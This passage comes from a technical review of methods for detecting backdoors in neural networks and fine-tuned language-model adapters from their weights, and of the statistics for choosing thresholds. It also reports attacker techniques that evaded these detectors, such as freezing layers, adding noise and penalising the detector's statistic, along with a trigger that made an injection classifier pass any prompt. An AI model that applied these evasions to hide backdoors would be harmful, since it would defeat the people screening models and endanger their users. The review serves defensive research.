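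The linear detector failed most clearly in round 13, where the test models had different data and different triggers from the training models. All seven versions of the detector scored between 0.51 and 0.56, while the best rival entry reached 0.93. According to Huster and colleagues, that entry was the only one above 0.8 and used a form of trigger inversion, which depends less on the training models. The linear detector had worked well on Fashion-MNIST when the trigger changed but the images and architectures stayed the same. The change of data may therefore have lowered its round 13 scores more than the change of trigger did, but the round changed both at once.

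ICSI's detector was inconsistent even within a single task, scoring 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

On round 16, the linear detector ranked models well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy of 0.69 was no better than giving every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored.

A detector can rank models perfectly even when all its probability estimates are too high or too low. For example, if it gives every clean model a 0.90 probability of being backdoored and every backdoored model 0.95, its ROC-AUC is 1. But with equal numbers of each, its cross-entropy is 1.18, and a threshold of 0.5 flags every clean model. The screener can correct this by using a few labelled models from the collection under test to recalibrate the probabilities or move the threshold.

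A few very confident errors can also produce a high cross-entropy alongside a high ROC-AUC. Suppose a detector gives each of 50 clean models a 0.01 probability of being backdoored. Of 50 backdoored models, it gives 45 a probability of 0.99 and the other five a probability of one in a million. Those five rank below every clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 0.90. They raise the cross-entropy from 0.01 to 0.70, close to the result on round 16.

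Reese and colleagues attribute ICSI's high cross-entropies to occasional confident errors. On round 13, the linear detector had a cross-entropy of 1.14 and almost no ability to rank the models, so it must have been confidently wrong about many of them. A detector's estimates won't necessarily be near 0.5 when the suspects are unlike the training models, so it is safer to check directly whether the suspects' features lie within the range of the labelled models' features.

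### How many labelled models are needed

The number of labelled models needed to train a detector varies widely. On Fashion-MNIST, Huster and colleagues needed 20 to get a ROC-AUC above 0.95 with sorted weights. They estimate that about 50 are needed in general. Xu and colleagues got good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, and the scores kept rising as they added more.

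These TrojAI rounds had 120 to 288 training models each, but the linear detector needs a separate classifier for each architecture, so each classifier trains on only some of them. Round 15 had 120 models in three architectures, or about 40 per classifier. Round 9 had 210 models across three language tasks with three architectures each, or about 23 per classifier. Many of the resulting classifiers performed poorly.

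Huster and colleagues tested whether the small training set explained the low scores in round 9. Once NIST had released the round's test models, they added these to the training set, for a total of about 93 models per classifier, and tested on the holdout set. Every classifier then had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77. In round 15, the detector scored 0.97 with fewer than half as many models per classifier. The number of labelled models clearly matters, but it does not explain a difference that large between the two rounds.

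Model size is probably part of the explanation. Reese and colleagues show that ICSI's detection accuracy fell as the models grew, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes in a large network, but has to make larger changes in a small one, which are easier to see. On round 9's question-answering task, Huster and colleagues likewise did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa.

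Model size is hard to separate from the number of labelled models available, though. Larger models produce more features, so a detector needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting, and Reese and colleagues caution that different architectures are not strictly comparable. For large language models, some researchers train detectors on adapters, the small sets of weights that certain kinds of fine-tuning add.

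The variety of the labelled models matters as well as their number. Twenty models were enough on Fashion-MNIST partly because one team had trained all of them on the same images, with two triggers and two architectures. Someone screening models from many suppliers would need labelled models that cover a similar range of datasets and training procedures, because otherwise the detector cannot learn which differences are harmless.

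### Comparing final layers with a clean average

Labelled models can also be used to define a typical clean model and to set how far from it a model must be to count as suspicious. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* with DFBScanner, which examines only the final layer of an image classifier.

It extends the signature Fields and colleagues found, an unusually high average weight in the target class's row of the final layer. Yu and colleagues found backdoored networks without that signature. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target row's average was ordinary, but the target class had the largest bias, the constant the final layer adds to each class's result. In other networks, only the shape of the weight distribution had changed.

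DFBScanner therefore calculates up to 62 indicators for each class. They include the row's average weight, variance and length, its bias, its angle to the other rows, and measures of how far each of these lies from the values for other classes. It averages the indicators into one score per class, so a ten-class network becomes a list of ten scores, *s*. The reference *s̄* is the average list for clean models with the same architecture and dataset. The detector then calculates the cosine similarity

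*s*·*s̄*/(‖*s*‖‖*s̄*‖)

and flags the model if the result is below a threshold. The class with the highest score is the probable target. Yu and colleagues' printed formula omits the square roots from the denominator, so anyone who follows it literally will get a different quantity.

For example, suppose the clean average for three classes is (0.40, 0.50, 0.45). A clean model with scores of (0.45, 0.50, 0.40) has a similarity of 0.996 to that average. If a backdoor raises the third class's score to give (0.40, 0.50, 0.95), the similarity drops to 0.93. Comparing models with the clean average also accounts for classes that score highly in every clean model, perhaps because they have more training images.

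Yu and colleagues chose the indicators and the threshold using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models that they had trained. In the most accurate version, they chose them separately for each of 18 combinations of dataset and architecture. They set each threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With so many backdoored models, F1 gives little weight to false alarms, and even a rule that flagged all 1,024 models would have an F1 of 0.92. Each combination also had only about nine clean models on average, too few to measure a false positive rate of a few per cent.

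The paper's headline figures are a detection rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95%. Both come from a reduced benchmark, in which DFBScanner flagged two of 210 clean models. The full benchmark had 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models. There the detection rate was almost the same, at 97.22%, but the false positive rate was 4.19%, or 16 clean models. The results also varied by dataset:

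| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 7.1% | 9 of 126 |
| German traffic signs | 98.4% | 0.7% | 1 of 150 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.2% | 7.1% | 6 of 84 |

On the reduced benchmark, the final-layer average alone detected 64% of the backdoored models and flagged 11% of the clean ones, even after Yu and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each combination, so the extra indicators were clearly useful. DFBScanner also detected all 120 models with all-to-all backdoors. Such a backdoor should not make any one row stand out within the network, but it can make the whole list of scores differ from the clean average.

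The models used to set the threshold had the same architectures, datasets and training settings as those under test. When Yu and colleagues used a random half of the attacks to configure the detector, the detection rate fell by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and hardly changed elsewhere. They did not test the detector on an architecture or dataset for which it had no clean models.

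They also tried a version that needs no labelled models to set the reference or the threshold. It compares each model's scores with those of every other model in the batch and flags models whose average similarity is unusually low. Each batch contained 11 to 25 clean models of one architecture, trained on one dataset, and a few backdoored ones:

| Backdoored models per batch | Detected | Clean models flagged |
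|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

These are among the most encouraging results for screening a mostly clean collection. But the clean models in each batch were unusually alike, because they shared an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe. Yu and colleagues do not give the cut-off or say whether they used labelled models to choose the indicators for this test. If most of a batch were backdoored, the same rule could flag the clean models instead.

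An attacker can keep the backdoor out of the final layer by training a clean model, freezing that layer and then training the backdoor into the earlier ones. DFBScanner caught only 11.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. Freezing the layer lowered the attack success rate by about eight to nine percentage points and clean accuracy by two to three. Penalising unusual weights and biases during training lowered attack success by only two to three points, but DFBScanner still detected 65% of those models on CIFAR-10 and 57% on traffic signs.

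## Comparing fine-tuned language models that share a base model

DFBScanner's clean references came from models with the same architecture, data and training recipe as the suspects. A screener can rarely get such closely matched models, but language models come close because most developers start from one of a few published base models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. A screener can group such models by base model and compare them within each group.

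### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuned models largely keep their base's order of units, as explained earlier, so a screener can subtract the base from each of them. If *W* is a matrix in the base and *W*′ is the same matrix in the fine-tuned model, the weight difference is

Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*.

This difference reflects the fine-tuning task, the random choices made in training and any backdoor that the fine-tuning added.

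The standard low-cost way to fine-tune a large language model is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It keeps the base weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the weight difference:

Δ*W* = *BA*.

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a rank of 16 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The file that holds these matrices is called an adapter, and users add it to their own copy of the base model. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), public repositories now host hundreds of thousands of adapters.

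Here is a small adapter of rank 2, with semicolons between the rows:

If *B* = [1 0; 1 0; 0 1] and *A* = [1 1 0; 0 0 1], then Δ*W* = *BA* = [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1].

Its singular values are 2, 1 and 0. An input along (1, 1, 0) comes out twice as long, an input along (0, 0, 1) keeps its length, and an input along (1, −1, 0) is mapped to zero. An adapter of rank *r* has at most *r* non-zero singular values.

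Comparing the products is safer than comparing the thin matrices, because doubling *B* and halving *A* changes the numbers in the file but leaves Δ*W* the same. LoRA software usually also multiplies *BA* by a constant from the adapter's settings, and the screener has to include that constant when comparing sizes.

### Twenty numbers for each adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used singular values to look for backdoors. They reasoned that a backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the weight difference in a few directions. Their detector examines the four matrices of one attention layer (query, key, value and output) and calculates five features for each:

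- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the concentration, σ₁/Σσⱼ;
- the entropy, −Σπⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of the singular values;
- the kurtosis of the entries of Δ*W*, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

In the small example, the concentration is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.64. If a backdoor raised the largest singular value from 2 to 5, the concentration would rise to 0.83 and the entropy would fall to 0.45.

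Calculating the singular values takes little compute, even for large layers. The detector factorises *B* into *QR*, where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular and have length 1, and does the same for the transpose of *A*. Multiplying one *R* by the transpose of the other gives an *r*-by-*r* matrix with the same non-zero singular values as Δ*W*. For a rank-16 adapter, the detector therefore decomposes a 16-by-16 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows.

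Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression on the 20 features for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each base, they used 400 clean adapters from eight datasets and 100 backdoored ones to fit the regression and set its threshold. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the poisoning rate was 1%, 3% or 5%. They then tested the detectors on 50 more clean and 50 more backdoored adapters per base, and the detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

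This is a strong result on an easy test. The test adapters came from new random seeds but had the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the training adapters. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets already used for training. According to the abstract, the test included coding and classification adapters, but the paper's breakdown lists none. The paper also does not name the datasets behind the backdoored adapters, so a difference in ordinary training data may have helped the detectors. A perfect score on 50 clean test adapters per base is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 7%.

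The features that worked best also differed between bases. This table gives each feature's ROC-AUC when used alone, averaged over the four matrices and reversed where a lower value indicated a backdoor:

| Base model | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
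| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The shape of the weight difference is more informative than its size, which reveals little. But when Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters using averaged versions of these features, similarity depended most on the base model. Adapters for the same base had an average cosine similarity of 0.32, compared with −0.15 for adapters for different bases. Screening adapters for a fourth base therefore requires building another labelled collection.

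How well the two groups separated also depended on which layer the adapter changed. Each adapter in these experiments changed only one layer, normally the 21st. On a combined measure of separation, adapters at layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07, while those at layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74. Adapters in public repositories often change every layer, so a detector that examines only one layer could miss a backdoor in another.

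An earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), is trained on the adapter's parameters instead of a short list of features. Its accuracy on LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B ranged from 98.3% to 100% across instruction-following and topic-classification attacks.

### Harmless changes that look like backdoors

Two clean adapters for the same base can differ because of their random seeds, ranks, tasks or training methods. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how easily such differences can hide a backdoor. The adapters in this study classified prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which are prompts that try to hijack a model. A trigger that cited an internet standard made them classify any prompt as harmless.

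Lelle measured the size of the weight difference in each of an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of those sizes. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the standard deviation perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. For the 7B version, with 19 backdoored and four clean adapters, its ROC-AUC was only about 0.65.

The reason was that, on the larger model, changing the random seed affected the statistic more than adding the backdoor did. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, whereas on the smaller model it raised it by about 4.2 standard deviations. These ratios are rough because there were only four clean adapters, but the clean and backdoored adapters on the larger model overlapped almost completely. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on that model had a ROC-AUC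 above 0.70. *PEFTGuard* did much better on another 7B model, so the problem may be reducing an adapter to one number rather than model size.

The useful statistic also changed with the base model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation scored 0.56, while the average size separated a set of six adapters perfectly. Thresholds did not carry over between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. That problem is easier to fix, because an adapter's settings include its rank, so the screener can set a threshold for each rank.

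A change in training method can reverse a classifier's rankings. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes a classifier that used similar singular-value features to identify what 38 adapters had been trained to do. Its ROC-AUC was 1.00 on these adapters, which all came from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. On adapters made by activation steering, its ROC-AUC was 0.00, meaning that it ranked every pair of adapters from opposite classes in the wrong order. The experiment concerned training objectives rather than backdoors, but a backdoor detector built on such features could fail in the same way when an uploader uses an unfamiliar method.

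Harmless fine-tuning can also trigger a simple outlier test. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared models with their shared base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and flagged any with unusually large changes to individual rows or concentrated singular values. The test flagged both a backdoored LoRA model, whose largest row change had a *z*-score of 14.64, and a harmless one, whose largest had a *z*-score of 14.08. The harmless model had the same LoRA settings but half as many training examples. One harmless model is not enough to estimate a false positive rate, but the example shows that a screener needs to know what harmless fine-tuning of that base normally looks like.

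### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a small set of clean fine-tuned models to check a suspect model for a backdoor. The method needs no backdoored examples and does not run the suspect model. It also identifies a likely piece of the trigger, which a tester can then try.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. A clean model gives the right capital whatever the user suggests. A backdoored one agrees with the user when the question starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", followed by correct answers, so that a method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual opening. Khilar used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA adapters, but froze the table that converts tokens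 (words or pieces of words) into vectors. An unusual change in that table would have been an easy clue.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral sentence openings. Record the average vector, *x*, that enters each layer.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model, the reference, from those of the suspect.
3. For each token, calculate the length of Δ*Wx*, averaged over the matrices that read the layer's input. Do this separately for the attention and feedforward parts of each layer.
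4. Calculate the same quantity for pairs of other clean models. For each token, subtract their mean from the suspect's score and divide by their standard deviation to get a *z*-score.
5. Take each token's highest *z*-score across layers 0 to 8.
6. Return the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

The smallest workable set is six clean models, one as the reference and five to form the ten pairs in step 4. Without that step, the scores mostly reflect the base model, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For example, if a common token scores 2.0 in the suspect and the clean pairs average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z*-score is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 0.9 but the clean pairs average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its *z*-score is 6, so it ranks above the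 common token. On three triggers that Khilar tested both ways, the method found all three with *z*-scores and none with raw scores. The clean models did not need to share the suspect's task.

Khilar finalized the statistic before inventing the test triggers. The top candidate was a piece of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and six in GPT-2-medium. The method also found all six triggers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports these separately because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of questions correctly.

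For detection alone, the screener can compare the suspect's highest *z*-score with a threshold, the highest score from clean models left out of the earlier steps. At first, this flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had moved less from the base. The difference between such a model and the reference consists mostly of the reference's own changes, whereas the models in the clean pairs in step 4 had moved about equally far. Khilar therefore rescaled each model's changes from the base to a typical clean size before comparing it with the reference. After that, none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold, and all the backdoored models in that test still did.

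Six clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, because zero false positives out of six is compatible with a rate as high as 46%. The Qwen threshold is based on a single held-out clean model. If the threshold is that model's score, another clean model trained the same way would have about an even chance of exceeding it.

### Attackers who know what the screener reads

Khilar also built attacks designed to hide the trigger from this method:

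| What the attacker did | Trigger piece returned first |
|---|---|
| Trained all layers normally | 14 of 14 |
| Froze layers 0–5 | 12 of 14 |
| Froze layers 0–5, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Froze layers 0–12 | 4 of 8 |
| Froze layers 0–12, then added noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalised the method's own statistic during training | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks, filling the frozen layers with random noise and adding the penalty, both left the attack success rate at 100%. The penalty also left clean accuracy unchanged. In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer, but another token had a higher maximum overall. Reporting the top candidate from each part would put the trigger on a list of about ten tokens. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

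Finding the correct trigger token also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In one Qwen model, retraining had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the attack success rate remained 97%. The method detects a trace that training left in the examined weights, but much of the backdoor behaviour depends on other weights, so a screener still has to run a flagged model with the suspected trigger.

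The largest models in these tests had about 0.5 billion parameters, and all the backdoors did the same thing on the same synthetic task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts. Lelle's results at 7 billion parameters give some reason to doubt that the method will scale, though the two statistics are quite different. Khilar had the most success in early layers, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the clearest separation in late ones. Full fine-tunes and single-layer adapters may leave traces in different places, so a screener can't infer from either result which layers to read in general.

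### When the base is the only reference

A screener who has the base model but no clean fine-tuned models can still subtract the base, but the result is less reliable. In Khilar's early test on three SmolLM2 models with the same trigger, the main trigger token ranked first, second and first against a clean fine-tuned model, and first, third and fifth against the base alone. On the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the token ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score against the base, too low for a short list of candidates. Khilar did not test the standardised score at that size.

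Zhong and Raghunathan use the base for a different purpose, to detect the trigger while the model is running. They apply a singular value decomposition to each weight difference:

Δ*W* = Σσᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ.

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction in the matrix's output, and a large σᵢ means that fine-tuning changed the output strongly along that direction. In the small adapter above, *u*₁ points along (1, 1, 0). Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from the output matrices of the attention and feedforward parts of each layer, 20 from each matrix. While the model processes ordinary text, their software records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include that value.

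The chance of a false alarm has a simple upper bound. Each monitored direction has two records, a highest and a lowest value. If *n* ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a particular record is 1/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance that it sets any record is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In practice, one input often breaks several records at once, so the actual rate can be much lower.

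Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, using backdoors that made language models comply with harmful requests. The method flagged all triggered conversations in six combinations and 99.8% in a seventh, with fewer than 1% false alarms. The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% across all nine, but its table shows only 66.7% for one LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some of that model's trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary text used to set the method's range. The method did much better when they repeated the test with other words.

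These figures measure the detection of triggered inputs, not of backdoored models. Someone screening a model before use has no triggered inputs, so every input they test may fall within the normal range. They could instead read the texts that come closest to the edges of that range, but as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, this reveals a backdoor only if its trigger appears in those texts. Strong directions also occur in ordinary models. In widely used versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions associated with emoji, translation and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

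The method is therefore most useful after screening, as a safeguard for a model that somebody has decided to use.

### When the base is unknown, backdoored or too distant

With a separate LoRA adapter, the screener can calculate the weight difference without the base's weights, because the adapter file already contains *BA*. The screener still needs the base's name to choose the right detector and threshold.

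Many people merge the adapter into the base and publish the combined weights. A screener with an exact copy of the base can subtract it to recover the adapter's changes, with some rounding error, though Lelle treats them as unrecoverable. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers near 0.05 in steps of about 0.00024, so changes much smaller than that may vanish or come out as a full step.

If the publisher does not name the base, the screener can correlate the suspect's weights with those of likely candidates. A close relative of the true base is a poor substitute because the difference will include changes made before the fine-tuning. For example, subtracting the original Llama's weights from those of a model built on its instruction-tuned version leaves all the instruction tuning in the difference, which could obscure a small backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing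 the fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting a base. Detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

Subtracting the base's weights also removes any backdoor they contain. If the base's weights are *W* + *D*, where *D* contains the backdoor, and fine-tuning adds Δ*W*, the subtraction leaves only Δ*W*. Comparing the model with clean fine-tuned references from the same base does not reveal *D* either, because they also contain it. Lelle assumes that attackers cannot alter the base because users can check its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. This check shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. The screener has to test the base separately, for example with BAIT, a single-model method that searches for the output an attacker may have planted. Every model in the group inherits from the same base, so the base needs to be tested only once.

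Backdoor detection can work on models whose weights were all retrained. Khilar's models were full fine-tunes, and Zhong and Raghunathan flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations in their own full fine-tunes. However, for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the difference between a full fine-tune and its base model can have 4,096 non-zero singular values, compared with 16 for a typical adapter. A detector trained on adapters may give meaningless scores for such a model, so full fine-tunes need their own reference models.

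Long retraining on new data makes comparison harder, because harmless changes accumulate and the units may take on different roles. Once the model's weights barely correlate with the base model's, subtracting the base weights no longer helps, and the screener has to treat the model as if it had been trained separately.

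## Choosing a threshold when most models are clean

Every method described so far produces a score, and the screener must choose the score above which to examine a model more closely. A threshold that works on a research test set can be nearly useless on a real collection, because the collection probably contains far fewer backdoored models.

### How often a flag is right

About half of TrojAI's test models are backdoored. Nobody knows what share of models in public repositories have backdoors in their weights, but a scan for a different threat, model files that behave maliciously when loaded, gives a sense of scale. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that its software flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, or about 1 in 3,400.

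Suppose a screener uses a detector with the rates from the 38 ResNet50 networks, where Hossain and Oates caught 19 of 22 backdoored models (86.4%) and passed 13 of 16 clean ones (81.25%). In collections of 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| Backdoored models | Caught | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 432 | 94 | 82% |
| 100 | 86 | 169 | 34% |
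| 10 | 9 | 186 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 187 | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same detector. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.864/0.1875, or 4.6. This raises odds of 1 to 1 to 4.6 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 to only 4.6 to 99. With 10 backdoored models in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.9% for half of the flags to be right.

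The estimate of 186 false alarms is very rough because it rests on only 16 clean models. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 4% to 46%, which corresponds to 40 to 452 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct would be 18% at the low end of that range and 2% at the high end. To show that a false positive rate is below 1%, a screener would need to test about 370 clean models and get no false alarms.

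Labelling errors add some doubt about these results too. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a software bug left two of the June 2020 test models without a trigger, though they are labelled as backdoored. Hossain and Oates don't mention removing them. If both were among the three ResNet50 networks they missed, the true detection rate was 19 out of 20. If both were among the flagged ones, it was 17 out of 20, and the false positive rate was 5 out of 18, or 28%.

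Trained detectors need a correction for the base rate as well. A classifier trained on a set in which half the models are backdoored estimates probabilities for a collection with that same proportion. If only 1% of the new collection is backdoored, the screener should divide the classifier's odds by 99. An output of 0.95 then corresponds to a 16% probability that the model is backdoored, and an output of 0.99 to a 50% probability.

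Other areas of computer security have long had this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls Stefan Axelsson's warning in 2000 that intrusion detectors need very low false alarm rates to be useful. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had rates of around 1 in 100. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, show a classifier whose ROC curve looks excellent although most of its alarms are false, because there is only one attack for every 100 harmless cases. They also warn against choosing a threshold from the test set's ROC curve, since it may perform quite differently on new data.

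Adding a middle category doesn't necessarily help. Tanveer tried a scanner with three verdicts (clean, suspicious and backdoored) on 22 models that had also been used to develop its rules. It labeled four of the five backdoored models backdoored and the other 18 models suspicious, including all 17 clean ones, so a screener who had to investigate every suspicious model would save no work. No clean model was labeled backdoored, which is encouraging, but zero out of 17 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 20%.

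### Correcting for many comparisons

Methods that compare models in pairs run more tests, so they are more likely to produce a false alarm by chance. The 38 networks form 703 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 35 significant correlations even if no two networks were related. If the tests were independent, a clean model compared with 22 backdoored ones would have a 1 − 0.95²² = 68% chance of at least one false link.

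The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 703 pairs, a correlation counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/703, or about 0.00007. This keeps the chance of any false link in the matrix to at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Dependence can make the correction stricter than necessary. If a clean model's 22 tests always agreed, a threshold of 0.05/22 would give it only a 0.2% chance of a false link, and the screener would lose detections unnecessarily.

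Hossain and Oates applied a Bonferroni correction, but three of the 16 clean networks still had significant links. With valid p-values, even one false link would have been unlikely. Either the p-values were too small, which is plausible given the problems with their significance test, or some clean networks really do correlate with other models. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix either problem.

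The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. Instead of trying to avoid every false alarm, it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false alarms. The screener sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the false discovery rate that the screener will accept. The procedure then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that model and all those before it. Here are the five smallest p-values from a batch of ten models, with *q* = 10%:

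| Position | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 |

The procedure flags the first four models. It flags the second, even though that model exceeds its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would flag only the first.

How much a correction costs depends on the strength of the signal. In the earlier worked example, comparing a suspect with the average of 19 known backdoored models shifted its score by 4.7 standard deviations. If 10 such models are hidden among 1,000, the expected results are:

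| Rule | Threshold for the p-value | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each model | 0.05 | 10.0 | 49.5 |
| 1% for each model | 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | about 0.001 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| Bonferroni at 5% overall | 0.00005 | 7.8 | 0.05 |

With a signal this strong, Benjamini-Hochberg is the best choice for most screeners because it avoids nearly all the false alarms and misses only about half a model more on average. If the signal is weak, the detector performs poorly at any threshold.

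Unlike Bonferroni's guarantee, that of the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't hold under every kind of dependence. It holds if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular technical sense. The 703 correlations may meet neither condition, since each network appears in 37 of them and the decomposition fits all the sources together. A more cautious version divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, so that the guarantee holds under any dependence. For 1,000 tests, the divisor is about 7.5, which removes much of the advantage over Bonferroni.

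Another problem with applying Benjamini-Hochberg to pairs is that it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged pairs, whereas the screener investigates models. It is better to combine each suspect's p-values into one first, for example by multiplying the smallest of its 22 p-values by 22, and then apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the suspects.

Even a valid false discovery rate is only an average across screenings. If 40 clean models share a base model with an unusual quirk, they may all pass most screenings and all trigger false alarms in the rest. That is much harder to deal with than the same number of false alarms spread evenly.

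### P-values from clean reference models

A screener who doesn't trust the theoretical p-values can replace them with a direct comparison. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that needs only a score and a set of *n* clean references. If higher scores are more suspicious, the conformal p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of references that score at least as high as the suspect)/(*n* + 1).

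If two of 99 references score at least as high as the suspect, *p* is 0.03. A clean suspect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 models, so it has a 3% chance of landing in the top three. The p-value is valid for any score, from Dixon's *Q* to the output of a random forest, but a useless score won't help detect backdoors.

The smallest possible value is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a serious limit when references are scarce. With the 16 clean ResNet50 networks as references, the lowest p-value is 1/17, or 5.9%, so no suspect could ever be significant at the 5% level. Khilar's six clean language models would give a minimum of 14%. The numbers needed are:

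| What the screener wants | Largest p-value allowed | Clean references needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag one suspect at the 5% level | 0.05 | 19 |
| Flag one suspect at the 1% level | 0.01 | 99 |
| Flag 10 of 1,000 at a 10% false discovery rate | 0.001 | 999 |
| Flag 1 of 1,000 at a 10% false discovery rate | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| Use Bonferroni on 1,000 suspects at 5% overall | 0.00005 | 19,999 |

These counts are minimums. With 999 references, all ten suspects have to score higher than every reference. Few screeners have that many suitable clean models, and almost none have enough for the last two rows. Testing fewer suspects reduces the number needed. If the screener first narrows 1,000 models to 100 on other grounds, such as an unknown uploader, flagging ten of them at a 10% false discovery rate takes only 99 references. This works only if the screener chooses the 100 without using the detector's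 scores.

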